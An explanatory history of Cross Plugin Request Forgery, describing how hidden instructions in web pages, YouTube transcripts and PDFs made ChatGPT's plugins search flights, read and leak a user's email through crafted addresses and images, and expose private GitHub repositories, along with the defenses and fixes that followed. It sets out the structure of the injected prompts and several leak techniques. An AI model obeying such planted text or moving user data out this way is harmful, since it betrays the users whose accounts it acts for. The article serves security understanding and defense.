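# Cross Plugin Request Forgery: how a web page could command ChatGPT's plugins

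## Before May 2023: plugins, shared context and the confused deputy

Cross Plugin Request Forgery (CPRF) is an attack on an AI assistant that can call outside services. Content that one service returns, such as the text of a web page, makes the assistant's language model call another without the user's consent. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described the attack under that name in May 2023, in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on the blog Embrace The Red. The target was ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In the best-known case, a web page obtained a summary of the user's latest email. Most of what the attack relied on was publicly known by the end of April.

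A language model by itself only produces text. To search for a flight or look through a mailbox, it needs other software that acts on that text. OpenAI announced plugins as a way to connect the two on March 23, 2023, in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023). A ChatGPT plugin was a third-party web service that ChatGPT could call during a chat, though OpenAI now uses the word for a different product. Twelve companies built the first ones, including the travel site Expedia and Zapier, whose software links thousands of other applications. OpenAI added its own web browser and code interpreter. The plugin store grew quickly, and *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) analyzed 268 plugins available there on June 6.

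### How ChatGPT called a plugin

The developer of a plugin wrote two files. The manifest gave the plugin's name, its login method and two descriptions of its purpose, one for people and one for the model. The API specification listed the requests that the plugin's server would accept and the data each request needed. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) Iqbal and colleagues reproduce the manifest of the travel site Kayak, which described a service for finding flights, hotels and rental cars. Kayak's API specification listed a flight search with fields such as the origin, and explained in plain English what belonged in each field. The model used these descriptions as instructions for using the plugin.

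A user first chose which plugins to enable for a conversation. *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification* (Rickard, 2023) gives the limit as three. ChatGPT then put the plugins' descriptions into the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from*, described this as a message "invisible to end users". When the user asked for something, the model picked a plugin if one looked relevant and used the conversation to fill in the fields of a request. ChatGPT sent that request to the plugin's server, which did the work and sent back a reply.

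That reply entered the same context as the user's words. The model could then write an answer or call another plugin. In an interview with Jan-Erik Asplund, *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future*, Knoop said that once Zapier had returned its result, the model would determine what came next, "such as sending a message to the user or calling another tool".

OpenAI did not publish how this worked, as Rickard noted, but the general pattern was familiar. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the developer Simon Willison explained that the model writes a line in a special format, ordinary code detects the line and runs the tool, and the result goes into the next prompt. He called ChatGPT plugins an advanced version of this pattern. So only text in the context could prompt a second call, and once a plugin had fetched a web page, some of that text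 came from a stranger.

One obstacle was OpenAI's rule that developers build a user confirmation step for POST requests. Web programs normally use POST requests to submit data and GET requests to fetch it. The rule only roughly separated dangerous requests from harmless ones. Kayak's flight search was a POST request although it changed nothing, while a request that read private data might be a GET. The rule also relied on each plugin's developer to add the step, and Iqbal and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence and some developers' experience that OpenAI did not fully enforce its restrictions.

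### What OAuth added

A plugin that searches public flight listings needs no access to the user's data, but one that reads the user's mail needs permission from the mail provider. It usually gets this through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner of the photos logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, then approves the request. The printing service receives an access token, a string that represents specific access for a set period, and includes it with each request for a photo.

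Zapier's plugin gave ChatGPT this kind of delegated access. Knoop told Asplund that the user installed the plugin, approved ChatGPT's access in an OAuth-style window, and then picked the actions ChatGPT could use. Someone nervous about automatic email could let it create drafts but not send them. After that, ChatGPT only had to send Zapier an instruction in plain language, such as to find the latest email from a certain person. Zapier's own language model turned the instruction into a request to Gmail, and Zapier signed the request with the key the user had already stored with Zapier. It then trimmed Gmail's response to at most 350 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and returned it to ChatGPT.

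The token or key in such a chain shows that the user once gave permission, but not why a particular request was sent. Gmail would receive the same valid request whether the user had asked for the email or a sentence on a web page had led the model to request it.

### Prompt injection and its indirect form

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a language model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2023) gave the example of a translation tool whose developer writes a prompt asking for a French translation and appends whatever the user types. If the user types a different request, the model may well follow it instead, because the developer's instruction and the user's text arrive as one block of text. Willison warned that the obvious remedies, such as special marks around the untrusted part or a second AI to detect attacks, had already failed.

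Here the attacker is the user. In *More than you've asked for*, a paper dated February 23, 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues argued that this would change once applications started to fetch outside content. An attacker could then put instructions on a web page or in an email and wait for somebody else's assistant to read them, which they called indirect prompt injection. They based their argument on an analogy with computer security: when a model follows instructions, processing text from an unknown source is like running code from an unknown source.

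To test the idea, they built a mock chat application on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time. Depending on the demonstration, it had tools for searching the web, fetching a page, reading an address book or sending email. In one test, a user asked when Albert Einstein was born, and the application retrieved a Wikipedia article in which the researchers had hidden a comment. The comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context and made the model search for a keyword that led to a longer set of instructions. The model then gave Einstein's birthday in a pirate accent. A 350-token Zapier reply could hold about ten comments of that size, so limiting its length does little against injection, although Knoop mentioned the limit as making the reply safe to feed to another model.

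Another of their demonstrations was closer to CPRF. The mock assistant processed an incoming email that contained instructions, looked up the user's contacts, and forwarded the email to all of them. The text of a single email had triggered a series of tool calls, including one that read private data and one that sent a message out.

The evidence was limited. All the tools in the mock application delivered prepared content, and none could reach a real website or mailbox. The model also often lost track of the attacker's goal. When the researchers tried to make it get the user to reveal their name and then leak it through a search query, it frequently ignored the injected instructions until they forced it to repeat the command in its own output. The researchers had no results on real products apart from a small demonstration on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and acknowledged that they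 could not verify whether current systems were vulnerable.

On ChatGPT they could only imitate retrieval, since plugins did not yet exist. They pasted in an article with an instruction in the middle, and ChatGPT talked like a pirate from then on. On March 1, Willison linked to an attack on a real assistant, Microsoft's Bing Chat, in which a web page open in the user's browser directed the chatbot to extract personal information. It was still unknown whether a page fetched through a real ChatGPT plugin could make the model use a second plugin that had access to the user's accounts. *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* describes Rehberger's attack, the first working theft of private data through plugins that Willison saw.

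### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short and, by Hardy's account, nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

The compiler, a program that translates source code, could write debugging information to any file the user named. It also collected statistics about its own use, and the operators gave it permission to write in its home directory so it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

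Hardy explains why the obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to add each new one to the compiler's list. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to put output there. The underlying problem was that the compiler acted on authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and had no way to keep them separate. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two.

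Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output hands the compiler a capability for the output file. Someone without access to the billing records has no capability for them to hand over, so the compiler never has to judge whether the request is proper.

Willison applied the term to AI assistants on April 25, 2023, and it fits closely. The model has the user's authority over a mailbox and uses it on behalf of whoever wrote a web page, who has no such authority. A language model is arguably the harder case. A programmer could at least find the separate lines in Tymshare's compiler that opened the user's file and the statistics file, even if it was unclear what to do about them. When a model processes the user's request and a stranger's web page in the same context, there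 is no separate line of code for each.

The browser is a more familiar confused deputy. In Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF), a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login credentials, so the other site treats the request as the visitor's own.

*Drive-By Pharming* (Stamm, Ramzan and Jakobsson, 2006) describes what this could do to a home router. A router normally rejects attempts to change its settings from the internet but accepts them from inside the home network, where the visitor's browser is, so being on the network serves as a login. A script on the malicious page finds the router's address, recognizes the model from the images on its settings page, and sends a request that changes the settings. This succeeds if the router has no password or still has the factory one. The attacker can then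 choose the directory server that translates website names into network addresses, and send someone who types in their bank's name to a copy of the site. The attack doesn't require a bug in the browser. Criminals did eventually attack routers. In January 2014, the security firm Team Cymru found several whose directory settings had been maliciously changed. These routers ran software vulnerable to CSRF and did not have default passwords.

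### Warnings in March and April 2023

OpenAI knew of some of the danger at launch. In its announcement, it wrote that red teamers (people asked to attack a product before release) had found ways for plugins, "if released without safeguards", to "perform sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent ...", get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. It said it was using these findings to restrict risky behavior, show users more clearly when a plugin was at work, and justify a gradual release.

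In that wording, the plugin itself is the source of the trouble. CPRF doesn't require a malicious plugin. One plugin can deliver a hostile page and another can carry out the resulting request, with both working as intended. OpenAI did limit its own browsing plugin to GET requests, which it said "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. Some risk remained because a web address can contain data. Greshake and colleagues had pointed out a month earlier that an assistant could leak a secret just by fetching an address that included it.

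Willison's April post gave an everyday example of the problem. Someone emails instructions for the assistant to delete all of the recipient's mail, and the assistant follows them when the recipient asks for a summary of new messages. Willison wrote that the best available defense was to ask the user to approve each risky action, but that people who see such requests all day would learn to click "OK" without reading them.

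The post itself proposed dividing the work between two language models, with ordinary software, called the controller, passing data between them. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a label. The privileged model receives only the label, which it uses to request a summary. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary under a second label, and shows it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to. An instruction hidden in the email might spoil the summary, but it never reaches a model that can send or delete anything. In ChatGPT's plugin system, by contrast, the same model read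 a plugin's reply and chose the next call.

Even with this design, an attacker could still send an email whose summary tricked the user into copying private data onto the attacker's website. Developers would also have to keep untrusted text away from the privileged model in every feature they added, and a single mistake would undo the protection. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" and asked readers for a better one. Researchers at Google DeepMind later identified a potential flaw in the design and proposed a more elaborate successor.

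## May 2023: the flight search and the stolen email

OpenAI began releasing plugins to the public on May 12, 2023, as the lawyer Ralph Losey recorded in *Testing a Red Team’s Claim of a Successful “Injection Attack” of ChatGPT-4* (2023). By May 19, Rehberger had made ChatGPT tell an unwanted joke, search for an unwanted flight and hand over a summary of a private email.

### The altered transcript

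The joke came through VoxScript, a plugin that could look up the transcripts of YouTube videos. The owner of a video can edit its transcript, and most viewers never look at it. At the end of the transcript of his own 30-second promotional video, Rehberger added instructions for ChatGPT to print a line saying that the injection had succeeded, then introduce itself as a hacker named Genie and tell jokes. When he asked ChatGPT to summarize the video, it followed the instructions. He showed the result on Embrace The Red in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. Willison linked to the post on May 15 and called the attack the first prompt injection against a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild.

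Anyone with access to plugins could try the same video. Losey tried it several times on May 18 and again early the next morning. Each time, ChatGPT introduced itself as Genie and told the same joke, but it never printed the success line. In *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Avram Piltch, the editor-in-chief of the technology site Tom's Hardware, reported that ChatGPT added a joke in about 20 percent of his attempts, usually left Genie out, and never printed the success line.

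Piltch also edited the transcripts of his site's videos. He could get ChatGPT to tell a joke or finish with the lyrics of a Rick Astley song, but not to print specific text, use emojis or skip the summary. The attention-grabbing phrase Rehberger had put before his instructions turned out to be unnecessary.

Losey thought that someone had patched the weakness soon after his tests, but he didn't explain why. A patch would be hard to detect with a success rate like Piltch's, because if each attempt works one time in five, five attempts in a row will all fail about a third of the time.

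A failed attack was also weak evidence that a plugin was safe. Piltch first tried hiding instructions in a PDF, and this failed with both PDF-reading plugins he tested. A week later, in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, he reported success with one of the two, AskYourPDF. This time the hidden text came from a tool by Kai Greshake that adds invisible praise to a résumé, and ChatGPT said the applicant looked like a strong hire. The different wording probably explains the different result, though Piltch did not test that.

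### The flight search

So far the attacker had influenced only what ChatGPT wrote. Rehberger's next post, *ChatGPT Plugins: Data Exfiltration via Images & Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, was mostly about a separate weakness that leaked a conversation through images. Near the end, he said an attacker could also call another plugin during an injection.

His example used WebPilot, a plugin that reads web pages, and Expedia's plugin. The user had ChatGPT visit a page that contained an instruction to look for flights. ChatGPT read the page through WebPilot and then called Expedia, with no further action by the user. Rehberger considered this a variant of CSRF and wrote that it needed a new name, "maybe Cross Plugin Request Forgery". By May 19 he had dropped the "maybe". The post came out shortly after the one on YouTube transcripts.

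Piltch repeated this test too, using a copy of a Tom's Hardware article with a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii added at the end. When he asked for a summary, ChatGPT summarized the article correctly. It then wrote that he had mentioned wanting such a flight, called Expedia without asking, and offered three flights with booking links.

He had not mentioned this. ChatGPT attributed the page's request to the user, a clear example of the confused deputy problem. Piltch's test is the best evidence that the cross-plugin call was a general weakness rather than a quirk of Rehberger's session, because the page, the wording and the account were all different.

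The flight search did little harm because Expedia's plugin only searched, and Piltch would still have had to choose and book a flight. Rehberger's warning that random web pages would soon "spend your money" therefore went beyond what he had shown, and he later conceded that the search used little besides time and tokens. But he argued that a plugin that ordered groceries would have been just as easy to call. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes cases from MITRE ATLAS (a public catalog of attacks on AI systems), lists the Expedia call as privilege escalation, meaning the attacker gained abilities they shouldn't have had.

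### The stolen email

For a more serious demonstration, Rehberger wanted a plugin that could act as the user, and found Zapier's, which could read mail, files and Slack messages. On May 19 he posted a screenshot on Twitter with the words "Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen". He withheld the injected text and asked why OpenAI had no human in the loop, which he said would at least mitigate CPRF. The security researcher Joseph Thacker included the tweet in an early explanation of the attack.

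Rehberger then published his own explanation, with the injected text, on Embrace The Red. The post dates from the last days of May or, at the latest, the first days of June, since it mentions an announcement at Microsoft's Build conference, which opened on May 23, and Adversa AI's *Prompt Engineering and LLM Security Digest for May 2023* (2023) listed it on June 4.

To see how the attack worked, suppose the newest message in the user's inbox is from a friend, Ruth. She writes that her book club has moved from Tuesday to Thursday and asks the user to bring a spare copy of the novel.

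The user asks ChatGPT to summarize a web page. ChatGPT calls WebPilot, which fetches the page and returns its text, including the attacker's instructions. The model follows them and calls Zapier to get the latest email. Zapier retrieves Ruth's message from Gmail and returns it. The context now contains the private message and the attacker's instructions for what to do with it.

The next part requires no plugin because the model only has to write text. It summarizes the message in 20 words: "Ruth says book club moves from Tuesday to Thursday, same place, and asks you to bring along the spare copy." Then it URL-encodes the summary, replacing characters that a web address can't contain. Each space becomes `%20`, so the result begins `Ruth%20says%20book%20club%20moves`. The model adds this to the end of an address on the attacker's server.

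Finally, ChatGPT calls WebPilot again to open that address, and WebPilot handles this like any other page request. No page has to exist at the address, since the request carries the data. Web servers normally log the addresses that visitors request, and the attacker finds Ruth's news at the end of a line in that log.

The exploit used Zapier to read an email and the browsing plugin to leak it. It never sent an email, so the user would have found nothing unusual in the Sent folder. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a later survey of such attacks, therefore classes the exploit as a loss of confidentiality through web browsing. Somewhat confusingly, it also describes the eventual fix as a confirmation before sending an email.

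### What the injected text was for

The injected text was a few sentences of ordinary English. Rehberger made sure it worked in the middle of a normal web page, so that an attacker wouldn't have to own the page and might only need to post a comment on it. Thacker suggested that a dishonest advertiser could place such text in ads across millions of pages and wait for people's assistants to read them.

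The injected text opened with a line in capitals announcing important new instructions, which Rehberger routinely used to get the model's attention. A command to print nothing followed, repeated three times, to keep the rest of the page out of the answer. The one exception was that ChatGPT should announce that the injection had worked and that it was reading the user's email. This announcement was for the demonstration, and a real attacker would have left it out.

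The prompt then listed the steps of the theft: find the latest email, summarize it, encode the summary, attach it to the address and load the result. The last sentence told the model that it didn't need to ask for permission and should carry on, so that the user would have a great experience. Rehberger added it because ChatGPT sometimes stopped to ask for confirmation.

That last sentence matters because ChatGPT's occasional questions were only a tendency of the model, which text from the attacker could discourage. A safeguard in the software around the model would not have depended on the model asking.

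The command to keep quiet seems to have worked less well. In the output Willison quoted from the May 19 screenshot, ChatGPT wrote, "I will find the latest email and summarize it in 20 words", then described the encoding and the final request. An attentive user could have noticed something wrong, though perhaps not in time to stop the attack.

### How strong the evidence was

Willison called this the first working theft of private data he had seen, referring only to ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger claimed more broadly that this was the first indirect prompt injection to both access and leak personal information through a confused deputy. Greshake and colleagues had chained similar steps in February, but with a mock mailbox. Thacker, who had also been researching prompt injection, wrote that the attacks had been mostly theoretical until then and considered this the best self-contained example.

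Rehberger documented his demonstrations with screenshots and recordings of successful runs but gave no success rates. The email theft may well have failed more often than the joke, because the model had to complete several tasks in the right order, including two plugin calls. Neither Piltch nor Losey reported trying the theft. Piltch's general impression was that ChatGPT followed injected instructions half the time or less, but he added that even 10 percent would be a good rate for a criminal with many targets.

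The attack also required the user to enable WebPilot and Zapier in the same conversation, connect a mailbox to Zapier, allow Zapier to search for email, and then direct ChatGPT to a page containing the attacker's text. Probably few people met all these conditions in the second week of the public release. Still, this was a reasonable way to use the product, because reading the web and handling email are two of the more obvious jobs for an assistant, and OpenAI let users combine them.

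One successful run was enough to show that the attack was possible and that neither ChatGPT nor either plugin reliably blocked any step. Zapier soon added a confirmation requirement to its plugin, which suggests that the company took the problem seriously.

The stolen text was only twenty words about a book club, but other emails are more sensitive. Thacker gave the example of a password reset message. An attacker who requests a reset on another website and reads the resulting email can take over the victim's account there. A summary of the email might omit the reset code, so Thacker's version of the attack asked for the code itself. He advised against combining web browsing with any tool that has sensitive access, at least until there was a good defense against prompt injection.

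### Comparison with Cross-Site Request Forgery

*CORSICA* (2020), a paper on web security, credits the name CSRF to Peter Watkins in 2001, but the attack is older. The security nonprofit OWASP explains it in *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* with the example of a bank customer, Alice, and an attacker, Maria. Maria sends Alice an email containing an invisible image whose address is a request to the bank to transfer money to Maria. Alice's browser tries to load the image, and if she is logged in to the bank, the bank makes the transfer.

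In CPRF, ChatGPT (the model and the software that carries out its calls) replaces Alice's browser as the deputy. It gets the user's authority from the access the user granted to each plugin, rather than from login cookies as the browser does.

The flight search fits this less well, since searching for flights needs no special authority. But definitions of CSRF vary on this too. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), a study of a browser defense, counts cases with different login requirements as CSRF because in all of them the attacker forges a request from one site to another.

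The important difference is what happens to the reply. The bank's response goes to Alice's browser, and the same-origin policy normally stops a page from one site from reading another site's data. If Maria made Alice's browser fetch a bank statement, Maria would not see it. This is why OWASP describes CSRF as an attack on requests that change something. To steal mail with CSRF, an attacker had to make a change that sent the mail elsewhere. *CORSICA* mentions a 2007 case in which a malicious page made the visitor's browser set up a Gmail filter that forwarded all messages to the attacker.

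Rehberger could skip that step because Zapier's reply went into the same context as the attacker's instructions, and ChatGPT had no equivalent of the same-origin policy to keep them apart. In a later post, *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, he wrote that requests that only read data are also dangerous in CPRF, because ChatGPT offered several ways to send the data to an attacker. A rule that required confirmation only for requests that change data would not have stopped the email theft.

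Reading data is as dangerous as writing it only if an attacker can get the data out. If ChatGPT had been unable to make the second WebPilot request or leak data another way, such as through an image, the worst outcome would have been Ruth's message appearing in the user's own chat.

Browsers can also leak data between sites. *Fetch Me If You Can* describes attacks in which a malicious page loads another site's private data as if it were a script, which works because the same-origin policy lets pages load scripts from other sites. The attacker must find a site that exposes its data in a suitable form, whereas ChatGPT's model could read any text that a plugin returned.

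The standard defense against CSRF would have been hard to apply to plugins. A website can put a secret token in its pages and reject requests that lack it. Maria can't read the bank's pages, so she can't supply the token. If Zapier had given ChatGPT a similar token, ChatGPT could have attached it to every request, including those that came from an attacker's page. In this respect CPRF is closer to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run inside the trusted site. OWASP notes that such code can defeat the token, citing the Samy worm, which read the token and used it to forge requests.

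CPRF is also easier to write. For CSRF, Maria needs to know exactly what request the bank's server expects. Rehberger could ask for the latest email in plain English and leave the details to ChatGPT and Zapier, which he thought would significantly lower the barrier for attackers. But CPRF is less reliable. A browser will load Maria's image every time, whereas Piltch often had to ask ChatGPT several times to get a joke.

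## 2023 and 2024: disclosure, fixes and the end of the first plugins

When Rehberger showed the email theft in May 2023, he had already spent weeks trying to get OpenAI to fix a different weakness, which let an attacker leak a ChatGPT conversation through images. He reported the two problems separately, but an attacker could combine them, using a forged plugin call to bring private data into the context and an image to send it out.

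### Leaking data through images

ChatGPT's answers could include images. The model wrote an image's address in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and the chat window automatically loaded the image. The address could point to any server and could contain data. In the example of Ruth's email, the injected text could have made the model add its 20-word summary to the address of an image on the attacker's server. The user's browser would then have sent the summary to that server while trying to load the image, without a second call to WebPilot.

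Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found this weakness at the end of March 2023, before most people could use plugins. His *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes a malicious page with a script that added instructions to whatever text a visitor copied. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT without checking it, the model ended its answer with a transparent one-pixel image whose address contained information from the chat. The instructions could also make the model add such an image to every later answer, which sent the attacker each new message the visitor typed.

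Samoilenko found it fairly easy to obtain the user's last prompt or a piece of code this way, but very difficult to get passwords. The attack also sometimes failed because ChatGPT's answers varied. Samoilenko still thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with Markdown images.

Rehberger independently found the same weakness and reported it to OpenAI on April 9, five days before Willison linked to Samoilenko's paper. He pointed out that plugins would allow the attack to be carried out remotely, since a web page could supply the instructions without the user pasting them. Rehberger said in May that OpenAI had replied that this was a feature and that it planned no changes. SecurityWeek later reported the same answer in *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* and asked OpenAI for comment, but the article includes no reply.

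Microsoft responded differently to the same flaw in its Bing Chat. Rehberger recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that Microsoft fixed it in May 2023 with a Content-Security-Policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load content.

### Zapier's confirmation

After the email theft, Zapier promptly changed its plugin to make users confirm requests. Rehberger stressed that Zapier had to verify who was confirming them.

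The user approves the request on Zapier's website, in a browser that is logged in to Zapier. If a link had been enough to approve the request without a login, the link would have entered ChatGPT's context, and the attacker's page could have included an instruction to open it. ChatGPT could have done so through WebPilot, just as it opened the attacker's address, and Zapier would have had no good way to distinguish this from a click by the user. The login prevents this because WebPilot doesn't have it and, unlike a secret token passed through the chat, it never enters the context.

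In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif described Zapier's system as a website where users "approve each request". The email theft involved reading mail but not sending it, so the system covered it only if users also had to approve requests to read mail. Saif worked on another email plugin and wanted to protect its users, but thought Zapier's approach made the product worse to use and asked for a middle ground. One reply suggested looking at OpenAI's careers page. Another pointed out that developers would already be using an easy solution if there were one. Some of Zapier's customers also disliked the confirmations. One, who used the plugin to update customer records, asked how to turn them off.

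### What only OpenAI could change

Rehberger thought OpenAI should solve the problem inside ChatGPT. He first proposed that one plugin shouldn't be able to trigger another by default, especially for high-stakes operations. Under that rule, ChatGPT would have had to ask the user before calling Zapier in the email theft, after it had read the web page.

Zapier couldn't enforce such a rule itself, because its server received only the request and not the page that had prompted it. To be safe, it had to ask users to confirm every request. ChatGPT could have asked only when text from another plugin was in the context, so a fix by OpenAI might have spared users many of the confirmations that Saif disliked.

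Rehberger also wanted ChatGPT to show which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send, perhaps letting the user edit the data first. He suggested isolating plugins from the conversation history, as in Willison's two-model design, and displaying images separately from the model's answer. He also asked for a security contract specifying which threats OpenAI would handle and which it expected developers to handle. In the meantime, ChatGPT had to treat a plugin's reply as possibly hostile, and a plugin had to treat a call from ChatGPT as possibly forged.

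OpenAI addressed the problem publicly on June 13 in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which introduced a new way for developers to connect its models to tools. OpenAI acknowledged "a proof-of-concept exploit" in which untrusted data from a tool made the model take unintended actions. It counted this among the "open research questions" and said it was working on mitigations. Willison observed that OpenAI had acknowledged prompt injection without naming it. Rehberger suspected that the exploit was his, though the post didn't credit him.

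OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to get the user's approval before a tool did anything consequential, such as emailing someone, publishing a post or buying something. Neither precaution addresses the email theft well. Even if WebPilot were trustworthy, it could still deliver a hostile page, and reading an email is unlike the actions OpenAI listed.

OpenAI also made user confirmation a condition for entering the plugin store. In *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, Dariel asked other developers why OpenAI had rejected a video plugin, and one of them replied with several store rules. One rule required plugins to enforce user confirmation before taking an action, and gave Zapier as the example to follow. Zapier's fix had become the standard for all plugins, but each developer still had to build their own version.

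### Chat with Code

In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger checked whether OpenAI enforced this rule. He collected the descriptions of all 445 approved plugins and found that 51 used OAuth, which suggested they could act for the user or reach private data. Over several weeks he sampled "a few" and found more that were vulnerable to CPRF. An attacker could use these to obtain personal information, steal secrets or run code on remote machines. His results show that OpenAI's review let vulnerable plugins through, but not how often, because he didn't say how many he tested.

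His main example was Chat with Code, a plugin for GitHub, where many programmers store their code in repositories. In the notes published with the plugin, its developer called it a "meta plugin". It had no fixed list of requests. ChatGPT could choose any function from Octokit, a library of commands for GitHub, and so could an attacker. Rehberger built a web page that made ChatGPT switch all of a user's private repositories to public. Anyone could then read the code, so the attack didn't need an image or a second page request to get the data out.

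Rehberger took down the instructions for that attack and offered readers a milder one to try on themselves. The milder attack created a new repository and added an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) to each private repository. By then he had contacted OpenAI about plugin vulnerabilities at least four times, with "little to no success or feedback". He had also written to individual developers, but some never answered, and some of the web addresses they had supplied did not work.

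A Reddit user posted a conversation in which ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub issue while Chat with Code and a plugin for reading links were enabled. This seems to have been an accident, as there was no sign of an attacker. Chat with Code's description gave creating an issue as an example of its use, which may be enough to explain why the model created one. The case reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Rehberger reported that OpenAI removed Chat with Code a few hours later because it didn't require user confirmation.

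OpenAI could evidently enforce its rule within hours, but Rehberger's published exploit hadn't prompted it to. The plugin's developer wrote that OpenAI had removed it for being "too autonomous" and planned to require confirmation before it posted or deleted anything. Even with that change, a web page might still have been able to make the plugin read private code. Rehberger warned that other plugins in the store remained vulnerable.

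### Documents and videos that held the data

In September 2023, Rehberger combined plugin calls with the image leak. A long conversation is awkward to fit in an image's address. A document or video made by a plugin can hold much more text, but an attacker doesn't know where the plugin has put the file.

The attack in Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* got around this by leaking only a link to a file containing the conversation. Injected instructions made ChatGPT send the conversation to a plugin, which saved it to a file and returned the link, as it would for any user. ChatGPT then added the link to an image's address, and the chat window tried to load the image. The attacker found the link in the image server's log and opened the file.

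This worked with a document maker, a diagram plugin and HeyGen, which produced a video with the conversation in its subtitles. Rehberger didn't need to write separate instructions for each, because ChatGPT could choose a suitable plugin from those the user had enabled. ChatGPT tended not to "back up" a conversation without further confirmation, but proceeded when he used a more neutral word.

Making a document doesn't require access to the user's email or code, so a search for OAuth plugins could miss tools useful to an attacker. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of his findings on September 23 and received only an automated response.

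### The image check of December 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could set up for particular tasks. Rehberger built one called The Thief, which offered a game of tic-tac-toe, asked for the player's email address and password, and sent them to his server. He described the attack in a blog post on December 12, and OpenAI began checking images later that month.

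The chat window now sent an image's URL to an OpenAI server and loaded the image only if the server classified the URL as safe. In a test described in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger tried a URL containing an email address, and the check blocked it. He then made 36 image URLs, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, and he used two to leak the word "hi".

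Nine symbols can in principle spell any text, since pairs of them give 81 combinations, but the model would have to encode the text correctly. The attack would also be slow and conspicuous, because the 107-character summary of Ruth's email would take 107 images even if every character had its own address. Rehberger suggested that OpenAI limit the number of images in each answer.

OpenAI's iPhone app didn't have the check yet, and Rehberger couldn't find out how the server decided which addresses were safe. Willison, writing on December 21, called the fix "half-baked" and expected that a creative attacker could get past it. Two months later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *A New Era in LLM Security* that they had got past it. When a user asked ChatGPT to open the researchers' website, ChatGPT leaked the user's chat history, whatever its length. The researchers disclosed their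 findings to OpenAI.

The check had gaps, but because it was a change to the platform, it gave everyone who used ChatGPT on the web some protection without plugin developers having to do anything.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found it on the public web. The crawler wouldn't have seen an address with Ruth's news at the end, because that address didn't exist until the model wrote it. The rule limits leaks through addresses but doesn't stop a page from containing harmful instructions. The security news site The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT automatically loading images from pages it summarized, which could help with phishing.

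### From plugins to actions

OpenAI retired plugins in stages, which partly explains why sources give different dates. It took them off ChatGPT's home screen on November 6, 2023, according to Gizmodo, while Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI's head of developer relations, told developers that they "aren't going away yet". Users could no longer start conversations with plugins from March 19, 2024, and could continue existing ones until April 9, according to the forum post *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, which repeats OpenAI's dates. Zapier gave its customers the same dates, but one sentence of its notice gives March 1 as the end of new conversations, probably by mistake. OpenAI said it was closing the plugin beta because users and developers had taken up custom GPTs, and didn't mention security.

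Custom GPTs could also call outside services, through what OpenAI named actions. This time ChatGPT itself could ask the user to confirm a call. Developers controlled this with the `x-openai-isConsequential` flag, which OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* explains. If a developer sets the flag to true for an operation, ChatGPT asks the user every time. If the flag is false, ChatGPT offers an "always allow" button. If the flag is missing, ChatGPT treats it as false for GET requests and true for all others.

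Rehberger had asked for a solution within ChatGPT, and this was a partial one. Developers no longer had to build their own confirmation page, and those who did nothing still got some protection. But developers decided which operations always needed confirmation, and repeated prompts gave them a reason to choose the weaker setting. In the forum thread *Custom GPTs*, someone complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time a GPT sent text to their server, and another member recommended setting the flag to false.

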